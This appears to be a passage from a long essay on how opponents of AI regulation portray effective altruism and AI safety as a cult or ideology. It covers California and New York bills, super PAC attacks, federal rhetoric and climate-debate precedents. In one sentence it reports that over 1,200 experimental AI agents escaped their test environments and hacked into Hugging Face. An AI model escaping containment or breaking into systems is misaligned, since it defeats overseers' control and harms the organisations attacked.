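The policy researcher Dean Ball made the most careful version of this attack in a piece for Pirate Wires, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He doesn't use the word "cult", but he says that effective altruists "occupy a parallel universe" and have created a "doomer echo chamber", which is close to saying that social pressure forms their beliefs. He notes that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and says it drafted the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the center's lobbying arm, said that it gave technical advice and that Wiener's office made the final decisions. The movement did have access to Wiener. Scott Alexander writes in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, that a former girlfriend of his explained AI risk to the senator before the bill existed.

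None of this helps a legislator judge whether a clause is any good. Interest groups often help to draft bills in California, and a rule about safety tests has the same effect whoever wrote it. The drafters' beliefs matter more where a law leaves room for discretion. Reason warned that effective altruists would staff the new division and decide what "reasonable" meant. That was a fair concern about the early version, and rules on appointments could have addressed it. Ball also made a good point about procedure. U.S. senators had heard from more than 150 people with very different views of AI, while he thought California legislators had relied on one small group. Legislators could fix this by consulting more widely, without deciding whether the group was an echo chamber.

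### Gray Swan

The complaint about Hendrycks's business interests was different because it concerned a particular clause, SB 1047's requirement for outside audits. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes AI security tools, which launched publicly in July 2024, two weeks after he testified for the bill. Friedman, in *California's Controversial AI Bill*, another Pirate Wires article, pointed out that Gray Swan might profit from the demand for audits. If so, Hendrycks would have been a bootlegger in Andreessen's sense.

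Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accountant's, which would check whether a company had done what it said it would, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. Friedman answered that even an accountant needs data, and that companies might buy Gray Swan's tools to produce it. The two were now arguing about what the audit clause meant and what Gray Swan sold, both of which legislators could check. Legislators could also have asked for disclosure or barred the drafters' companies from the new market.

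On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company also said it would never become a compliance auditor. That removed most of the problem, though it did not affect whether compulsory audits were a good idea. Supporters then exaggerated his sacrifice. Alexander wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity, but corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Musk's AI company that Hendrycks says he turned down.

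The same standard applies to the bill's opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote an article against SB 1047 that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress relied on. According to a report quoted in Astral Codex Ten, none of them mentioned Li's billion-dollar AI start-up, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Readers who trusted Li's expertise needed to know that. Alexander also speculates that Pelosi opposed the bill because of her investments, or to hurt Wiener, a possible rival to her daughter for a seat in Congress. He admits this is conspiratorial and offers no evidence of her motives.

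### How much the label mattered

The attacks on effective altruism probably mattered much less than the other objections. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", which does not suggest that she saw it as the work of a cult. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, said it would punish entrepreneurs and small businesses. The Markup (2024) found that the large companies focused on the testing requirements and other safety provisions. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach. Companies that the bill would regulate had an obvious reason to oppose it, whatever they thought of effective altruists.

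The bill passed despite the label, by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Ball wrote that nearly everyone relevant outside effective altruism opposed it, but Californians supported it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. The label may have helped rally investors and start-up founders on social media, some of whom then lobbied the governor, but nobody has measured that effect.

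### Two accounts of the veto

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objects that the bill overlooked smaller models, could give the public a false sense of security, and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Ball thought the veto was wise. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he argues that the bill tried to do too much at once, and that important parts, such as identity checks on data-centre customers, had received almost no debate. He also notes that Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session and had written that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Newsom would have had little reason to write that if he thought AI risk was a cult's fantasy. Ball was much friendlier to AI safety after the veto. In August he had called its influence on Wiener toxic, but he now described the movement as "a long-term friend" of people who want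 technological progress.

Supporters didn't believe Newsom's explanation. Alexander pointed out that opponents had feared the bill would cover small developers, so hardly anyone was asking for it to cover more of them. He suspected that Newsom was returning political favors. The investor Ron Conway, who apparently lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. The donation makes the suspicion reasonable, but Newsom could also have thought the bill was bad.

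Alexander also used share prices to test the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. Lovely (2024) quotes Yann LeCun asking whether the bill would end California's technology industry. Just before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors expected the law to cut a company's value by 30%, the veto should have raised its shares by roughly 10%. The shares of four large AI companies rose by an average of about 0.5%, the same as the market. This is good evidence that investors didn't expect a disaster for those companies. But an expected loss of 3% would have produced a rise of only about 1%, which is easy to miss among daily price movements.

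### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the largest models. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) presented as a successor to SB 1047. The bill relied mainly on disclosure and required large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, and Newsom signed it that autumn.

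SB 53 offers a rough test of why SB 1047 failed. If the main problem had been the movement behind SB 1047, a second bill with similar backers should have failed too. Both bills had the same author, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists two of the same sponsors. The requirements had changed much more than the people. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Newsom's own experts had laid the groundwork for SB 53 and the Center for AI Safety was no longer a sponsor. Perhaps the center's name had become a liability, or perhaps it had other priorities. Nathan Calvin, who had defended SB 1047 for the center's lobbying arm, later became general counsel of Encode, which sponsored both bills.

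New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* explains that the act requires large developers to publish a yearly safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill's main champions, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had wanted fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations but accepted $3 million. In a June 2025 poll, 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

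### The campaign against Alex Bores

By then Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan, and the super PAC Leading the Future had chosen him as its first target. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it acts independently of candidates. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future had received $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. Newsio (2025) quotes the PAC calling the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws".

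Josh Vlasto, co-leader of Leading the Future, told reporters that Bores wanted to appease his "ideologically motivated doomer supporters", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Voters mostly saw different messages. The advertisements below came from the group and Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic races.

| Date | Format | Main accusation against Bores |
|---|---|---|
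| December 2025 | Video, nearly $120,000 | "Wrong on AI"; he wants "Albany bureaucrats" in charge of AI and has backing from groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" |
| January 2026 | Television and online, $326,000 | He made money from technology for immigration raids while working at the data company Palantir |
| March 2026 | Leaflets | Associates of Bankman-Fried support his campaign |
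| Around the start of June 2026 | Television | Corporate interests have "bought and sold" him |

IFS's *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025) and Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* give the wording of the December video. Grigera Naón's *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name* (2026) describes the leaflets, and Fortune (2026) reports on the last television advertisement.

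The wording quoted in these reports doesn't include "cult" or "effective altruism". The closest is the line about Bankman-Fried, which From the New World had already used against SB 1047's sponsor in 2024. It works on people who have never heard of effective altruism, because they only need to disapprove of fraud. It is also guilt by association, since his crimes had nothing to do with whether AI companies should report accidents. Some insider language probably did reach the public, since Bores's campaign mocked the super PAC for posting technology insiders' grievances to people who had never heard the word "doomer".

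The Palantir accusation was about Bores himself, so if true, it was more relevant to his fitness for office. He denied having worked on the company's immigration contract, and his lawyers demanded that Think Big stop running the advertisement. One of Leading the Future's donors had co-founded Palantir.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the spending at $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, mostly from groups that favour AI regulation, including one backed by Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a total of $21.3 million for the two main networks alone. Bores's defeat is poor evidence that the attacks worked, since his allies spent more than twice as much as his attackers, and Lasher had $10 million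 in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same agenda in Congress, so the result was not a defeat for regulation either. Calvin told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the super PAC attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally, but the journalist Piper had also concluded before the vote that the attacks had gained Bores support (*The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, 2026). She thought Leading the Future had copied a strategy from cryptocurrency, where it worked because few voters cared about the issue. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, doubted that voters cared much about AI either. In one survey, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues.

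In the general election, both networks mostly avoided the subject. Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican "MAGA warrior". Groups on the other side also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Campaigners on both sides evidently thought other messages would persuade voters better than an argument about doomers.

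Kovacevich thought the spending was partly a signal to other politicians, who might hesitate to sponsor a bill if it could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. That threat would work even on a legislator who had never heard anyone call AI safety a cult. It didn't deter Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he responded by campaigning against the super PACs' money. He won his state Senate race the same week Bores lost, and said he would keep working on AI.

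## The federal fight: effective altruism as a political opponent

The advertisements against Alex Bores seem not to have mentioned effective altruism, but its opponents in Washington attacked it by name. They first complained about who worked there. At the end of 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for *Politico*, wrote that "a small army of adherents" was dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. An unnamed biosecurity researcher called this "an epic infiltration". The article was part of a series on groups that depend on Open Philanthropy, according to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a post on LessWrong.

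Later reports included funding figures. The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government offices, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that in 2023 it received $11.8 million from Good Ventures, another organisation run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Legislators should want to know this, because advice from a fellow funded by people with strong views on AI needs checking against advice from people with other backers, as it would if an oil company had funded her.

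"Infiltration" suggests something worse, that officials had no views of their own and outsiders supplied them. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected this in VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, saying that officials had worked on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into" policymaking and that anyone who thought officials were being duped was wrong. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk firm Eurasia Group, had a more useful criticism. Once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, he said, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance". An office advised only by such people may neglect everything else, but it can address that by hiring someone with other interests, without having to decide whether it was infiltrated.

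### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, extended the complaint from officials to the public, saying that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had paid for propaganda against it. His evidence came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), these donors had together put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

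This research supports the claim that a few rich people pay for much of the movement. Weiss-Blatt concludes that it is top-down and "not a grassroots movement". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, thought the picture "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. Both could be partly right. Donors can make a field grow without telling anyone in it what to say, though grantees usually know what their funder thinks. The total also covers much more than publicity, including technical research at AI companies that Open Philanthropy paid for.

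Sacks claimed that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion, citing polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including what newspapers may print. A better comparison would use countries where these donors spend little. If people there are as wary of AI as Americans are, the donors probably didn't cause the wariness. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about.

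The theory was convenient for supporters of preemption. Earlier in 2025 the Senate had removed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from the budget bill. State laws are hard to override when voters want them, but if a few donors had manufactured the demand, Congress could override the laws and claim to be protecting voters from manipulation.

But some opponents of the ban had reasons unrelated to extinction. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the ban would have undone protections for children she had just helped pass. The industry's super PAC also made a different argument through its nonprofit arm, which told policymakers in November 2025 that federal standards would protect children, jobs and intellectual property, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Congress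 still did not act, and in December Trump issued an order against state AI laws, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* notes.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, warning of unsafe development practices and saying that people were underestimating what AI could do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). His colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Coxon's posts drew 173 million views within about two weeks.

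Company leaders soon joined in. Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the industry needed a way to pace development, to keep AI systems under control as they began to develop themselves. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the idea in July.

Trump responded within a week. On 13 September, in Ireland, he described people who wanted to slow AI down as a negative force. The next day he posted that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were a hoax, and compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. Stan (2026) reports in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* that Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

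Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question weakens his case, because people who organise a hoax usually expect to gain from it, and Trump thought these people were asking for their own ruin. Under Andreessen's theory about bootleggers, this problem doesn't arise, because the rules would ruin smaller rivals instead.

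On the same day, The Free Press published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. The comparison leaves out that Lenin's party seized power, while the groups Sankar attacks were mostly asking an elected Congress to pass laws, which a later Congress could repeal. He has a stronger point if a law hands decisions to private experts whom voters can't remove.

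Sankar also says that the movement's reasoning "leads in strange directions", such as treating the welfare of shrimp as urgent. Many readers will find that ridiculous, but it is irrelevant to whether AI models should be independently audited, since a senator can support audits without having any opinion about shrimp.

A Pentagon account made the same attack in a slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", which the White House reposted. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to make the military submit. By 17 September, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration’s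 pro-AI meme campaign*, the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy" in a meme campaign.

None of these statements contains the word "cult", though the memo that circulated in the White House called the movement cultish. The web address of a report on Sankar by the conservative site Townhall, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (Bolt, 2026), includes "the AI doomsday cult", but the headline is milder. Like a cult charge, the officials' statements attribute a warning to the ideology of the people who give it. They also let officials name an opponent other than the companies' chief executives, whom the administration needs to stay ahead of China.

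### Johnston's investigation of the attackers

Tyler Johnston examined whether the backlash was ordinary scepticism or a campaign by the AI industry and its political allies, and published his analysis on 25 September in the newsletter Model Republic. He had a side in the dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies.

Johnston found his 10,000 or more Twitter posts through keyword searches, with the help of AI tools. Besides the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", his nine lines of attack included:

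- linking AI safety to the "woke left";
- criticising METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities;
- arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

All the arguments existed before September. Johnston dated the surge to Coxon's resignation by counting how often the accounts used each argument each day. He thinks Amodei's essay probably explains the attention to METR.

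Many of the most active accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included the White House, the *All-In* podcast (which has ties to the White House), Andreessen Horowitz, and two political groups with industry backing, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Another was Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors. Johnston concluded that these accounts had generated and amplified much of the argument.

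Johnston also reported evidence that complicates this conclusion. Some heavy posters had no known ties to the industry, such as the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about safety as industry hype. Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are promoting warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too.

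None of this is strong evidence of a coordinated campaign. The timing fits a plan, but it also fits hundreds of people reacting separately to the biggest AI story of the year. The number of posts supporting Coxon must have risen on the same days too. Searches also find accounts with large followings more easily, and those are more likely to belong to investors and officials than to ordinary sceptics.

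Similar wording would be better evidence of coordination, and Johnston had found some in an earlier case. In January, more than a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) called the similarities between their posts suspicious. People who react separately to the same news seldom choose the same phrases. But the influencers could have copied one another, and only payment records or messages would show whether they had coordinated.

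### The Stanford Review's investigation of the warnings

A month later, the Stanford Review published an investigation of the other side. The Review is a student paper that Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel helped start in the 1980s. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown by exploiting the Hugging Face hack, the employees' letter in July, and Coxon's resignation.

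Wang begins with two bills in Congress. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped their test environments. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. In the current election cycle, Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign and the largest to Obernolte's.

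Donations are a fair reason to read a bill closely. However, federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings add up gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. Both men also represent California, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Lieu's press release said he acted quickly because the agents had hacked into Hugging Face, which might have led even a legislator with no donors to introduce a bill that week.

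The rest of the evidence concerns two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, which gave organisational support to the employees' letter. Wang found that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, opened an account on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Those are real ties, but a third, through Longview Philanthropy, is weaker. Hedley was a director there from 2024 to 2025, and Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. Bankman-Fried's businesses collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Wang says Hedley started at Longview.

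Wang also cites Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, for his earlier work at the Roots of Progress Institute. That organisation champions technological progress, so his work there is weak evidence that he wants to slow it down. Adler also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic. The donation is more relevant because it shows a shared political aim in 2026, though it doesn't show who planned what.

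Wang has established that people with links to effective altruism helped to organise the letter, but not that they planned the campaign beforehand, which is what "premeditated" means. They could not have planned the escape of OpenAI's agents. Collecting 1,300 signatures in a week shows that they were ready to act, as a fire safety charity might be after a fire. Drafts or messages from before 21 July would be much better evidence of a plan.

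Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) comes closer to providing such evidence for September. Its unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety figures, was booking Coxon's interviews. One said that the firm had also arranged interviews for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, somebody knew about the announcement in advance, and the resignation was a planned media event. Such planning is common among whistleblowers and doesn't imply that Coxon was insincere.

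Both investigations rely heavily on links between people, which are weak evidence of a plot. Open Philanthropy has funded so much AI safety work that almost any group in the field will have some connection to it, whether or not anyone coordinated a campaign. Investors who oppose regulation would likewise have attacked Coxon whether or not anyone organised them. In each case the link is nearly as likely without a plot as with one. A reader who accepts either Johnston's network or Wang's as proof of a conspiracy has to accept the other as well.

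### Discrediting witnesses

The attacks gave people a reason to discuss Coxon instead of what he had said. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* objected that he was new to Anthropic and not senior, had no impressive technical background, and had clearly arrived intending to quit. It also complained that the *Wall Street Journal* did not mention his short time there until the tenth paragraph of its article.

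Some of this matters. Coxon spent only a short time at the company, so he saw less of it, and readers needed to know that before relying on his account of its practices. If he also hid a public relations firm's help after saying that he wasn't working with any outside organisation, as Pirate Wires alleges, people should trust his other statements about himself less. But discrediting him doesn't explain why Hubinger, who was senior and still worked at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right.

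METR was a more important target, because several proposals for regulation depend on outside evaluators. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared such evaluators to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and called them a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". It noted that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders. Views on immigration do not affect whether an AI model can break into a computer, and other evaluators can repeat METR's tests if a company gives them access.

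The foundation also described METR as Anthropic's favoured evaluator. This is a better objection, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its models may hesitate to criticise the company. A law could address this by letting the government choose the evaluators, which would also give METR's critics some protection.

### The cost to conservatives

Attacking effective altruists as left-wing does the most damage to the conservatives who work with them, so Humans First, a group that campaigns on AI from the right, was an obvious target. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, met the two leaders of the Center for AI Safety in 2025, and that they began discussing the creation of Humans First that summer. Allen thought the centre's warnings might be exaggerated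 but were compelling enough to build a movement on.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* presented this history as an exposé, calling Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had disguised to deceive conservatives. The Dossier is right about the group's origins, which conservatives who joined may have wanted to know. But Allen describes an alliance between people who disagreed about the danger but wanted some of the same things. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who both signed the group's founding document, have long been outspoken. To show that they were duped, The Dossier would need evidence that someone misled them about what they were signing.

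The accusation can still deter legislators without that evidence. A Republican legislator who plans to meet Humans First now has to consider the risk of a headline about "EA dollars", and the easiest way to avoid one is to cancel the meeting. Nobody has counted how many have done so. Johnson's support for Trump doesn't show whether the accusation worked, since a Republican Speaker would usually back a Republican president anyway.

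### A regulatory question becomes a partisan one

Legislators can disagree about when an AI company should have to report an accident without splitting along party lines. But a Republican will find it harder to side with a movement that his president's officials have contrasted with Americanism. Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation". She adds that critics have spread material about members of the movement who favour open borders or think gender is a social construct. Such views can repel a conservative voter who has never thought about AI audits.

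Conservative media had already been describing AI in partisan terms. In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, a study of Fox News, Hansen (2026) calls the result "red-techno scares". Such coverage can make AI rules look like a way for the left to control speech, which is also how The Dossier and Foundation for Freedom Online describe AI safety.

Democrats have little reason to defend effective altruism. In October, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) attacked it from the left, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The administration says effective altruists would hold American companies back, while Gyauch-Lewis says they serve those companies' owners. Williams wants humanists to take over the campaign against superintelligence. If other groups led it, opponents of regulation would find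 it harder to make a vote on AI about effective altruism.

### The bills and the president in December

The attacks did not keep legislation off the agenda. None of the three major proposals in Congress was law by 4 December 2026, but none would override stronger state laws either, so Sacks's side had not won preemption in any of them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe how they differ:

| Proposal | Main supporter | What is distinctive about it |
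|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to others |

The last of these would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

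Trump had partly backed away from calling the danger a hoax. In October he announced a task force on superintelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. All three proposals include a power to block the release of a model, which is hard to reconcile with that position.

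## The climate precedent: "environmentalism is a religion"

Donald Trump called climate change a hoax (ABC 17 News, *As young conservatives try to get climate on the agenda in 2024*) long before he said the same of fears about AI. Other critics had been calling environmentalism a religion even before that. Climate scientists have had more than twenty years to answer them, and measurements from that period show which of the critics' claims were right.

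### Crichton, Nelson and Dyson

Michael Crichton, the novelist who wrote *Jurassic Park*, gave the best-known version of this charge in a speech in San Francisco in September 2003. *Remarks to the Commonwealth Club* (Crichton, 2003) likened environmentalism to Jewish and Christian belief. In Crichton's comparison, unspoiled nature was Eden, pollution was the fall from grace, organic food was the communion wafer, and a judgment day was coming for "energy sinners" unless they found salvation in sustainability. He also compared environmentalists to a man whose placard predicts the end of the world, and who writes a new date on it when the old one passes.

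Ten days later Robert Nelson, an economist who had spent 18 years at the US Interior Department, gave a more scholarly speech, which he published as *Environmental Religion* (Nelson, 2004). He called environmentalism a religion in the sense that Marxism is one, and pointed out that environmentalists often said so themselves. The legal scholar Joseph Sax, for example, had described himself and his fellow preservationists as "secular prophets". Nelson allowed that people can want cleaner air or less cancer without any religious conviction.

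Nelson also thought economics was a religion, with economists as its priests and great dams as its cathedrals. At a 2010 forum, *Economic Religion vs. Environmental Religion in America* (Nelson, Hayward and Stackhouse, 2010), he said economists and environmentalists readily agreed that the other side had a religion, but were uneasy when he said the same of their own. He said that "religion" was "not a pejorative word for me" and that everybody had one. If so, the label can't discredit environmentalists, because it applies to their critics too.

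In *The Question of Global Warming*, a 2008 review for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Freeman Dyson called environmentalism the world's leading secular religion and its ethics "fundamentally sound". He accepted that carbon dioxide was rising, but complained that some environmentalists had made the danger of warming an article of faith, and that most climate scientists treated doubters with contempt. He also reported that many doubters thought warming distracted the public from nuclear weapons and social injustice. AI ethics critics similarly argue that talk of extinction distracts from other problems.

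Dyson's optimism depended on his own forecast that trees genetically engineered to lock carbon away underground were likely within twenty years. The climate scientists at RealClimate (2008) replied that this would work if trees could be persuaded to drop diamonds instead of leaves. That period ends in 2028, and nobody is yet planting such forests on a large scale. Dyson later admitted that he was not an expert on the subject, according to The Humanist's *Spoil the Earth, Spare the Child*.

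### From analysis to "climate cult"

Crichton's version was hostile from the start and soon entered political debate. Rush Limbaugh read parts of the speech to his radio audience, and a supporter filed it with the White House budget office in December 2003 as an argument for stricter scientific review of regulations. National Review reprinted the end of Dyson's essay but told readers that he believed in human-caused warming.

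Later politicians made the comparison without the qualifications. Vivek Ramaswamy, who ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023, was attacking a "climate cult" even before the first debate, where Heatmap reported that the audience booed him for calling the climate agenda a hoax. At a later debate he urged Americans not to bend the knee to "this new religion", according to WBHM's *What did Alabama students think of the climate change quip*. Yet his campaign told CNN that he believed climate change was real and objected to the policies. TIME described a wider pattern of Republicans starting to accept that the climate was warming while rejecting measures to slow it. Crichton had used "religion" to explain why people believed something he thought false, whereas Ramaswamy used it against people whose central factual claim he said he shared.

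In a March 2025 press release, the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, quoted its head, Lee Zeldin, on "driving a dagger straight into the heart of the climate change religion". He wrote much the same in a *Wall Street Journal* article reproduced by the EPA, tying the phrase to overhauling rules on the endangerment finding. That finding, the agency's 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health, was the legal basis for regulating them. The agency reversed it in early 2026, and Zeldin told the Heartland Institute, which rejects mainstream climate science, to celebrate its "vindication" (FOX 35 Orlando's *EPA chief tells climate skeptics to celebrate rule repeal*). By August, a court challenge to the reversal still had no timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That?.

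The agency also gave reasons for the repeal that a court can examine, unlike the claim that climate policy is a religion. One was that the agency had no authority to regulate climate change. American faith leaders reacted to the religion claim with "confusion, sadness and anger", according to Inside Climate News' *Faith Leaders Push Back After EPA Head Disparages Climate Action as ‘Religion’*.

### How Crichton's argument has fared

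Comparing environmentalism to the story of Eden, sin and judgment addresses only the form of the belief. Crichton's list of failed predictions is a better argument because it addresses evidence. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation in America in the 1980s, and others had predicted that half of all species would be extinct by 2000, but neither happened. Crichton was also right that birth rates were falling almost everywhere, although the United Nations now expects the world's population to peak at about 10 billion in the 2080s, a later and higher peak than in the forecasts he preferred.

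He did much worse when he listed facts that he said newspapers would not print:

- **Second-hand smoke.** He said it had never harmed anyone and that the EPA had always known this. The EPA had in fact classified it as a cause of lung cancer a decade earlier, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 2006 that it also causes heart disease.
- **The pesticide DDT.** He said it did not cause cancer or kill birds, and that banning it had killed tens of millions of people. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has since classified it as a probable cause of cancer. It thinned the eggshells of eagles and pelicans so badly that their numbers collapsed. The American ban of 1972 did not forbid its use against malaria abroad.
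- **Antarctic ice.** He said the total was increasing. Satellite measurements show that Antarctica lost about 2.7 trillion tonnes of ice between 1992 and 2017.
- **The Sahara.** He said it was shrinking. Its southern edge did become greener after the droughts of the 1980s, but Natalie Thomas and Sumant Nigam found in 2018 that the desert had grown by about 10% since 1920.

Crichton told his audience that he could cite journal articles for all this, but that the articles would persuade few listeners because religious beliefs don't depend on facts. He was using the charge of religion as a reason not to show his evidence. In a later speech, *The Case for Skepticism on Global Warming* (Crichton, 2005), he argued from published data. Its summary did not mention Eden, and scientists could answer the speech as a scientific argument.

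The environmental movement told the same story of Eden and judgment when Ehrlich wrongly predicted famine as it did when climate scientists correctly predicted warming. We therefore can't tell whether a movement is right from whether it looks religious.

### What climate scientists did about it

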